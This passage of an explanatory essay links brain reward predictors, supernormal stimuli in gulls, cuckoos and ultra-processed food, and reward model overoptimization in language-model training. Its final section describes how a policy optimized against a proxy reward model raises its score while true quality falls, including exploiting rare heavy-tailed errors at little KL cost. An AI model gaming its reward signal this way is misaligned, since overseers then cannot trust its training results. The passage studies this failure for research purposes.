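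4. The predictor can set off the alarm without the detector. Someone who hears that there is a spider behind them then feels a jolt before seeing anything.

The fourth step creates a difficulty, because a warning about an unseen spider doesn't make the innate detector fire. If the predictor treated that as a mistake, it would correct itself:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (detector's signal − old prediction)

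In an invented example, a warning produces a prediction of 0.8, where 1 is full alarm, and the learning rate is 0.25. The detector's signal is 0, so the prediction falls to 0.6. After five such warnings it is 0.19, and the person hardly reacts.

Byrnes's solution is to vary the learning rate. The predictor learns while the person is attending to what their eyes are seeing. While they are imagining or remembering, the learning rate is zero, but the predictor still runs, so the reaction stays at 0.8. Whether the predictor learns depends on attention, not on whether the detector is firing. If learning stopped whenever the detector was silent, false alarms would never fade. In Byrnes's version, someone who looks carefully at many harmless corners will gradually stop being nervous about them.

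A reader of the post asked why a person who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes, since the cortex is representing the bike too. Byrnes accepts that something like this happens, with the predictor treating the bike, the basement and the lighting each as weak evidence of danger. Any one of them might produce too little alarm to notice, but all three together would produce more. If spiders jumped out of five different bikes over a few months, he expects the person would become noticeably nervous around bikes.

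### Generalizing before the reward

The switch matters because of where generalization happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed rule issues a reward and the learner then generalizes from it. Seeing a spider triggers a penalty, and the learner comes to dislike similar situations, including believing that a spider is nearby. But the belief itself triggers no penalty, and in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the learner will eventually notice the difference and stop minding the belief. Someone who saw a spider would then feel better after closing their eyes.

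If the learned predictor acts before the reward is issued, the belief produces a real penalty each time, which keeps training the rest of the brain to treat it as bad. Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward. He argues that this is why people can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

The argument is stronger for things a person will never see than for an unseen spider. The person often goes on to see or feel the spider, so an ordinary value function would also learn that nearby spiders are bad. By contrast, an unhappy friend in another country may produce no sight or sound that an innate detector could pick up. If people go on caring about such a friend, something has to keep the feeling from fading.

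Byrnes also believes that circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Asterisk reports that experimenters have found such circuits in tickled rats. A predictor trained on those occasions could gradually come to respond to social awkwardness or a joke. Learned predictors may also cancel an innate reaction. In his sketch of why small children fear strangers, the sight and sound of an unfamiliar adult trigger fear by default, and a prediction of safety and comfort learned from familiar adults switches it off. He offers this as an exercise and does not insist that it happens in humans.

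### How well the mechanism is supported

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the use of attention to control learning, and describes his specific accounts of social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. The published evidence for the predictors is weaker than "rock-solid". He places most of them in small clusters of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, but has not located them more precisely. He lists several possibilities for the switch, including a change in the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and says he doesn't know which is right.

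Fruit flies provide some evidence for many separate teaching signals. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of its internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, where the fly forms associations. This resembles a set of predictors, each with its own training signal, but it doesn't show that a fly's predictors can trigger innate reactions to things out of sight.

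The 2025 work on social need concerns the innate part of the mechanism. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help to produce an unpleasant state during isolation. This state drives the mouse to seek company and to interact more than usual once it finds it, much as a lack of salt makes an animal want salt more. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that combine the mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These findings support the idea that the steering subsystem contains specific social circuits. They do not show that a learned predictor connects such circuits to an animal's idea of a companion, which is the part of the theory that answers Turner.

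To look for one of the missing pieces, Byrnes suggests that experimenters find an innate detector for members of an animal's own species, such as the face detector, trace which groups of cells it sends signals to, and test those groups one at a time. He also hopes that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain will be available within years. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory, but says that its biological and algorithmic details still need to be worked out and that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

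### Birdsong

Young songbirds learn even the standard they use to judge their own singing. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song, then practices thousands of times while its brain compares each attempt with the memory. Dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it.

The rats' innate rule for salt needed no such memory, since saltiness is the same for every rat. A bird that has to match whichever adult it grows up with can't inherit its standard. It seems to inherit the urge to copy, together with circuits that store a song, compare sounds with it and turn the result into a teaching signal. The reward function therefore includes a learned part, the stored song. If a tutor's song were faulty, the young bird's standard would presumably be faulty too, and the bird's dopamine neurons would reward it for getting closer to the faulty song.

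The error signal also depends on who is listening. It is sharp and corrective when the bird practices alone, but the same circuits suppress it when the bird sings to a potential mate, and the bird performs what it already knows. This lets the bird try risky variations in practice without spoiling a courtship.

According to Asterisk, Byrnes's theory explains this by proposing that the bird first learns something like a predictor for "my song matches my tutor's", then uses it to train its singing. This predictor only loosely resembles his others, which learn to anticipate an innate reaction, such as alarm at a spider. There is no obvious innate reaction to a good song match, and the brain has to retrieve the right moment of a stored song and measure how far the present sound is from it. Birdsong suggests that some learned evaluators work by comparison with a remembered example.

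Birdsong is the closest of these cases to a language model's reward model. Both store a standard learned from others' behavior and use it to score many attempts. But a bird learns the standard and the song in the same brain, and it turns the scoring off when it is performing rather than practicing.

### Does empathy come free?

Most people find it unpleasant to see a friend in pain. Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and AI researcher, proposed in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that this needs no special circuitry, though he marked the post "pretty speculative". In his account, a brain learns to predict how good or bad its own situations will be, and the learned predictor generalizes to similar situations. Another person's injury resembles one's own, so the predictor responds to it as well.

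Sutskever made a similar suggestion on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that empathy emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. He hoped something like this might help an AI system care about other sentient beings.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies to Millidge that eating chocolate and watching a friend eat it are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that have much in common. For example, someone can love feta and dislike tofu. He also thinks the predictor would soon correct itself. If watching a friend eat chocolate makes a person's brain predict the taste of chocolate, the prediction is wrong because no chocolate arrives. After enough of these errors, the predictor should learn to tell "I am eating chocolate" from "she is eating chocolate", and the shared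 pleasure should disappear.

Millidge's first answer is that people do become less sensitive to other people's pain after seeing a great deal of it, as the argument predicts. His second is that he does not claim generalization alone accounts for all of human empathy, only that it supplies raw material that evolution or AI training can shape into kindness or its opposite. The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that a predictor learned from one's own experience can also respond to other people's, and that something else must determine the effect of that response. They disagree about how much of the response would survive without dedicated circuits to protect it.

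In Byrnes's proposed circuit, a predictor learns which concept in the cortex goes with actual pleasure or pain, but only while a person is attending to their own bodily feelings. The person also learns that pleasure goes with smiling, partly from noticing their own smiles. If a woman called Zoe then walks in, an innate detector for other people fires and pulls attention away from the person's own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the person's concepts for feelings can respond to thoughts about Zoe. Her smile weakly activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor fires.

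The learning rate is zero at that moment, so the predictor doesn't correct itself for the person's own lack of pleasure. A gate opens only while the detector for other people is active, which lets the steering subsystem treat the signal as information about Zoe. Another innate variable registers whether she counts as a friend or an enemy. Her pleasure feels good if she is a friend and bad if she is an enemy. Byrnes derives compassion, spite and a desire for approval from this circuit.

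Spite supports his view. Generalization alone would make anyone else's misery feel somewhat bad, so enjoying an enemy's misery requires some extra mechanism. Millidge can reply that this mechanism is the shaping he allows for, but then much of the explanation comes from the shaping.

Animal evidence does not yet distinguish between the two views. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and others in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, since a happy squeak from the other rat might be rewarding in itself.

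Byrnes's account also leaves an easy way to escape the signal. If thinking about a suffering friend is unpleasant, a person can think about something else. People sometimes do this by leaving jobs with traumatized patients, or by no longer seeing a friend who is always miserable. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why they don't always do it. Part of his answer is that the cortex learns its picture of the world by predicting what will happen, so a person who knows that a friend is unhappy can choose not to visit but can't simply decide to believe the friend is happy.

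## Exaggerated stimuli that fool gull chicks, reed warblers and human eaters

The spider detector in Byrnes's example also fires at centipedes, because they have the few features it responds to. Most such errors do little harm, but they do more when someone or something keeps producing the features without the thing they used to accompany. Biologists use the term supernormal stimulus for an exaggerated cue that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does.

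Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, did much of the early work. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that an innate response always depends on only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A male stickleback defending a territory attacks a crude dummy with a red belly much more fiercely than an accurate model without one. Robins attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

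### A striped rod and a gull's bill

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen (1955) explains in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* that newborn chicks tend to peck at any red object within reach, and in nature this leads them to the parent's bill. The chick therefore doesn't need to recognize a gull to get fed. A ten-year-old who had heard Tinbergen on the radio wrote that a tame young gull had walked up to her little sister and pecked hard at a red scab on her knee.

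*Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, a study of yellow-legged gulls, cites a high correlation between how often chicks peck at the red spot on their parents' bills and how much the parents feed them.

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported showing newly hatched gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked more at some unnatural heads, such as those with a long, narrow bill, than at normal ones. They responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which hardly resembled a gull.

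Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did so with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She hatched chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and counted their pecks over 30 seconds at a striped red rod 3 mm thick and at a flat card model of an adult's head.

| Test | Chicks | Pecks at card head | Pecks at striped rod |
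|---|---|---|---|
| Rod, head from the side, head from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| Heads with one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The chicks clearly pecked more at the rod than at the plain head in the first two tests, but in the third the difference was small enough to be chance. Their pecking rate for the rod was almost the same in every test, while their rate for the plain head varied by a factor of two. Ross-Smith suggests that a chick reaches its maximum rate once a model has enough of the rod's features. That does not explain why the chicks pecked so much at the plain head in the third test, because she had added none of those features to it.

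The second test shows which features matter. Adding three white stripes across the red spot raised the pecks from 10.4 to 17.1. Swapping the colors to give a red bill with a yellow spot raised them to 13.9, though with so few chicks that gain could be chance. Doubling the length of the bill or making it as thin as the rod made almost no difference. The four gains add up to 10.9 pecks, close to the complete rod's gain of 10.5. If a chick's nervous system adds up the evidence from separate features, whether or not they make up a gull, an object can draw more pecks than any real gull by having more of each feature.

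It is less clear why chicks like white stripes. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, so the red spot looks long and thin. But Ross-Smith's model of a head seen from below drew no more pecks than the side view. Chicks of several gull species whose adults have no red spot also respond unusually strongly to such stimuli.

Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Worms, insect larvae and small fish can be thin, reddish and banded, and parents bring more soft food in the first week. Her chicks chose food items that shared the rod's features. In an earlier experiment by Conover and Miller, chicks called when they saw model heads but were nearly silent as they pecked vigorously at rods. If this explanation is right, the rod triggers a separate preference for food rather than fooling the chick about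 its parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out the simpler possibility that the preference for the rod is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

These experiments show how an object can exploit an innate detector, whatever the detector is connected to, but none of them measured reward. Learned detectors have a similar weakness. If an animal learns to respond to one color and not to a nearby one, it may respond most to a new color that is even less like the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift, and some researchers regard it as essentially the same phenomenon as the response to exaggerated stimuli.

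### What Tinbergen's data showed

The preference for red is the best-known part of the gull work, but its history is complicated. Tinbergen left data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate later compared the sheets with the published accounts. Machteld (2013), his former student, describes this in a blog post that includes the abstracts of ten Cate's two papers on it.

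In the original experiment, chicks pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to his mistake of showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Over the years, his accounts of when and how he did the experiment and what he found moved further from the data sheets. Ten Cate discusses expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to see what they expect, as one possible reason.

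Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it again did not draw the most pecks. When they showed all the models equally often, the red-patched model drew the most and the others ranked in the same order as before. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he never did the experiment he later described. These papers concern the color of the patch, so they do not affect the evidence on the rod.

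Losing interest also helps protect chicks from bad cues, and Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience. Gull chicks encounter striped rods only in experiments, and pecking at a rod or a scab wastes little effort.

Experience does not correct every innate response, though. Tinbergen describes a study of a cichlid fish in which a male raised alone courted a silvery ball, while normal males never courted any model, however accurate. In fighting, however, the isolated male and the normal males responded to the same crude dummies.

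### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

A female common cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or young out of the nest. It stays in the nest for 17 to 20 days, compared with 11 to 14 for the warblers' own young. The warblers feed it about as often as they would feed a whole brood.

In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how a single cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood. To test whether size was the explanation, they placed single blackbird or song thrush chicks, which are much bigger than warbler chicks, in reed warblers' nests. The warblers did not bring them enough food. According to a report in Times Higher Education, a blackbird chick received only one chick's share until the researchers played recorded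 cuckoo calls beside it, and then it received enough for a whole brood. The cuckoo's call is a rapid "si-si-si" that sounds like several chicks at once. Since the blackbird chick's size and gape did not change, the extra food must have been a response to the sound.

In later experiments, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) showed in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* that reed warbler parents respond to both their nestlings' brightly colored open mouths, or gapes, and their loud begging calls. More chicks present more gapes and make more calls, and hungry chicks beg harder, so the two signals together are a good guide to how much food the nest needs. A cuckoo chick has only one gape, a weaker visual signal than a nest full of them, and compensates by calling unusually fast.

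For example, suppose parents bring food in proportion to gape area plus call rate, and four warbler chicks together produce 4 units of each, for a total of 8. A cuckoo chick with a gape of 2 units then has to call at 6 units to get the same amount of food. These numbers are invented, and real warblers may combine the signals differently.

Ross-Smith lists the cuckoo as a natural supernormal stimulus because its large gape and intense calls are more stimulating than those of the hosts' young. This is true when the cuckoo is compared with one warbler chick. But its gape is a weaker stimulus than a whole brood's, and its calls make up for the difference, so the cuckoo is closer to imitating a normal brood than to exaggerating one.

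Cuckoos evolved to exploit this gap because those that drew more food from their hosts were more likely to survive and breed. The same has happened in greater and lesser honeyguides, which kill the host's chicks and get as much food as an entire brood of bee-eaters or barbets. Warbler chicks have less to gain from exaggerating this much because they would take food from siblings that share many of their genes. This helps explain why the chicks' signals stayed reliable enough for parents to depend on.

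### Why hosts rarely reject the chick

Some hosts throw out eggs that look unlike their own, and in response their parasites have evolved eggs that match closely. So it is surprising that reed warblers keep feeding a chick that soon looks nothing like a warbler. The conference lecture *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* discusses two explanations for why hosts accept parasites, and suggests that each is right in some cases. One is evolutionary lag, meaning that the hosts have not yet evolved a defense. The other is equilibrium, meaning that a defense would do the hosts more harm than good.

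A defense against strange chicks could harm warblers because they would have to learn what their own chicks look like. If a warbler memorized its first brood, much as a gosling memorizes its mother, and that brood were a cuckoo, it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. Learning to recognize eggs is safer, since the cuckoo's egg usually lies among the host's own.

To illustrate the size of this loss with invented numbers, suppose that cuckoos parasitize one nest in ten, and that warblers breed in three seasons and learn from the first.

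- Nine warblers in ten learn correctly. Each can expect 0.2 cuckoos over the next two seasons, so rejecting them saves at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 broods per warbler.
- One warbler in ten learns the wrong chick. It then rejects its own young in an average of 1.8 later nests, which costs 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 broods per warbler.

The gain equals the loss only if every warbler that rejects a cuckoo raises a full replacement brood that season. Some will fail because the cuckoo has already destroyed the first brood and the breeding season is short, so learning does more harm than good. This would be true even if cuckoos were common, because changing the share of parasitized nests changes the gain and the loss equally.

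Some hosts reject cuckoo chicks anyway. *Cuckoo calls?* (Taylor, 2003), a message to an Australian birdwatching list, cites a 2003 paper on such hosts by Langmore, Hunt and Kilner. They suggest that the begging calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo have evolved to resemble those of one of its hosts, the superb fairy-wren. Hosts that reject chicks must have some way around the problem, perhaps an innate standard for their own chicks or one learned from more than one brood.

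Where hosts do not reject chicks, other factors limit the damage. Two parents can carry only a limited amount of food, and some hosts remove foreign eggs before they hatch. Each cuckoo also needs a pair of foster parents, so cuckoos cannot become too common without running out of hosts.

### People and ultra-processed food

Human appetite evolved when sweetness and fat usually indicated energy and most calories came with bulk and chewing. Factories can now separate these properties. This is an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait works badly because the environment has changed, as with the caribou that time their migration by day length.

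Researchers often use a scheme called NOVA to classify foods by how processed they are. Its most processed category, ultra-processed food, includes soft drinks and packaged snacks. According to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, such foods supply more than half of the calories Americans eat and about 90% of the calories Americans get from added sugar.

Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested the effect of these foods in a trial published in 2019. Twenty adults of stable weight lived on a research ward for 28 days. They were offered a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food for two weeks and a diet with none for two weeks, in random order. They got three meals a day plus snacks and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the food offered on the two diets for total calories, protein, fat, carbohydrate,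 fiber, sugar, sodium and energy density (calories per gram).

*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that participants in a study by Hall's team ate 508 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The extra calories came from carbohydrate (280 kcal) and fat (230 kcal), and protein intake did not rise. The review criticizes Hall's team for not reporting who classified the foods or how the classification was checked.

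The trial did not vary one property of the food at a time, so researchers disagree about what caused the difference. One hypothesis is that ultra-processed food is so appealing that people keep eating, like chicks pecking at the striped rod. But the participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, a paper on possible causes, notes that participants also reported no difference in how filling the meals were. These ratings weaken the hypothesis but don't refute it, because in Berridge's account people can want something more without enjoying it more.

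That paper emphasizes energy density and eating speed instead. The diets in Hall's study had matching energy density only when drinks were counted, so the solid food on one diet could still have more calories in each mouthful. Soft food also takes less chewing, and fullness takes time to build. In an invented example where fullness takes 20 minutes, someone eating 30 kcal a minute would take in 600 kcal before stopping, and someone eating 45 kcal a minute would take in 900, even if the food were no more exciting.

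The steady protein intake suggests that people may eat until they have had enough protein, but this would not easily explain the result because the two diets offered similar proportions of protein.

People respond to the calories in their food to some extent. The passive overconsumption hypothesis holds that they eat about the same weight of food however many calories it contains. Someone who ate 400 g would get 400 kcal from food with 1 kcal per gram and 1,000 kcal from food with 2.5. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a reanalysis of the meals in Hall's trial, found that people were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, which partly limits the harm from such food.

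A longer trial tested whether healthier ultra-processed diets would avoid the problem. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They received an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, and could again eat as much as they liked. Both diets followed the UK government's Eatwell Guide.

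The participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food, a difference of about 0.9 kg for someone who weighs 90 kg. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points, so the real effect could be very small. The weight loss on ultra-processed food does not contradict Hall's result, since the participants were probably eating a less healthy diet before the trial.

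*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, finds that people in feeding trials consistently took in more energy and had worse weight outcomes on ultra-processed diets. But the trials included only about 10 to 55 people each and lasted between two days and eight weeks. Longer-term evidence comes from studies that follow people without controlling what they eat. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Health Outcomes* describes one that followed 8,451 Spanish graduates, none of them overweight at the start, for a median of 8.9 years. The quarter who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 26% higher risk of becoming overweight than the quarter who ate the least. This is weaker evidence of cause than the trials provide, because people who eat a lot of such food may differ in other ways.

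A food company that tries many recipes and keeps the best sellers will tend to keep foods that people eat in large amounts, even if it doesn't know which property is responsible. Fullness still limits each meal, and people, unlike gull chicks and warblers, can decide to change what they buy. The 2025 trial report calls for guidance on food processing in addition to existing dietary advice.

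## Optimizing a language model too far against a learned reward model

Training a language model against a reward model optimizes its answers for the reward model's score, much as a food company optimizes its recipes for sales. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

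### Replacing the human raters with a model

Engineers had often seen the effect, but measuring it properly would have taken a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. The researchers used most of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

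The researchers then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time and used the gold model only to check the results. They set the scale so that the policy's average score started at 0 and one point of gold reward was one standard deviation.

They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters alone: the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This still changes which answers come out. An answer that outscores a fraction u of what the policy usually writes becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

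KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000, so each extra nat takes nearly three times as many answers.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winners under a proxy with 12 million parameters included these:

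| Answers sampled | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer that the reward model scored highest was correct when ten were sampled but wrong when a hundred were. Results on single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

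### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold reward then fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how much gold reward each step away from the starting policy brings, and β sets how quickly that benefit wears off.

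Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 under best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence, which requires sampling about 1,400 answers. It falls back to 0 at d = 5, which would require about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n is hard to push far past its peak. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

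The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted those results well. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

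Making the policy larger did not make overoptimization worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The experiment covered only those two sizes.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial model but did not improve the gold reward, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

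The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth. For the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. The curves therefore show how a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model, or a tired human rater, departs from what people want.

### Regression to the mean

Part of the loss would occur even with an unbiased proxy. Suppose the proxy score of an answer is its gold reward plus a random error. An answer with a very high proxy score probably has both a high gold reward and a lucky error, so its gold reward will usually be lower than its score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If both quantities follow a normal distribution with an average of 0,

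expected gold reward = proxy score × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of error)

When the gold reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected gold reward of 2 and an expected error of 2. Selecting for high scores therefore favors errors that raise the score as much as it favors better answers.

This explains why the results fall short of the proxy score, but not why the gold reward eventually falls, because in this formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length itself, even when extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been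 better. They think regression to the mean lowers α, and the proxy's failure on unfamiliar answers produces most of β.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the size of the rare, extreme errors also matters. Suppose the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is right except for one answer in a thousand, which it overrates by 10 points. An answer that scores 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary answer with a large error, because the chance of a true value of 10 is less than one in 10²². Selecting answers with that score would therefore yield answers no better than average. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential, this keeps happening however high the scores go.

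The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that the starting policy writes an answer scoring above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that wrote such answers once in every 200 would raise its average score by about 5 points or more, for a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, one answer in 20,000 would give the same gain for about 0.0006 nats. Nearly every answer would be the same as before, so the average quality would hardly change, but the training record would show a large gain in reward.

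Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, the KL penalty is enough, and loosening it raises the true reward without limit. They found that open reward models seem to be light-tailed. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model.

But Gao's gold reward did fall, which should not happen under the assumptions of the light-tailed proof. The most likely reason is that real errors are related to quality, as with length, and Kwa and colleagues agree that their independence assumption probably fails in practice. They also think training against a heavy-tailed proxy might not find the harmful policies, since many other policies score well too.

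### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

- The gain is the rise in average gold reward over the starting policy.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among answers.
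- K is the optimization budget, the number of nats by which the policy may differ from the starting one.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. It stands for how far a comparison made for one prompt is useful for others.

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. The model assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the starting policy chooses among candidates independently of their rewards.

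The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound concerns the budget. Because the starting policy chooses blindly, the rewards of its answers are spread normally around the average, and a standard inequality limits how far a change of K nats can shift that average. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term shrinks as t grows and the second increases. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

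The second bound comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM on average are candidates for the prompt. Choosing any other answer brings no gain on average, because the data carry no information about it. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and the same minimization, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives the formula's second limit.

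A policy can come close to this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. For large budgets, picking the best available answer from this ranking achieves at least 1/√2 of the ceiling.

With p = 0.01, a value invented for illustration, and 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. The maximum gain is then about 4.2σ, and allowing more than 8.7 nats of optimization can't raise it. Ten times as much data would raise it to 4.7σ. When data are the limit, doubling the maximum gain requires a logarithm four times as large, so 2pM has to rise to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

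To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern held slightly less closely when noise made a third of the labels wrong.

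The evidence for the fourth power in particular is weaker. For the smallest proxies, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variance, not significantly different from the line in √(ln M), and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. If the gain is linear in ln M, doubling it would take only the square of the data. Tests on the larger proxies with clean labels favored √(ln M). The fitted lines also include a free constant, so doubling the measured gain need not take exactly the fourth power. Each prompt always contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts, and the number of prompts varied in proportion to the amount of data.

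In the formula, the gain also levels off with harder optimization but never falls, because the ideal proxy in the proof gives an average score to any answer it has no data on. Real reward models extrapolate instead, and can give a high score to answers unlike any they were trained on.

### Ensembles, budgets and fresh labels

One remedy is to train several proxies and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Only the last two rules penalize disagreement, by giving a score below the mean. If four proxies give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, the mean is 3, the lowest is 2, and the mean minus half the variance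 is 1.

In their experiments, both of those rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. When they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with single proxies. In that case, optimizing against the mean alone did lead to overoptimization. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

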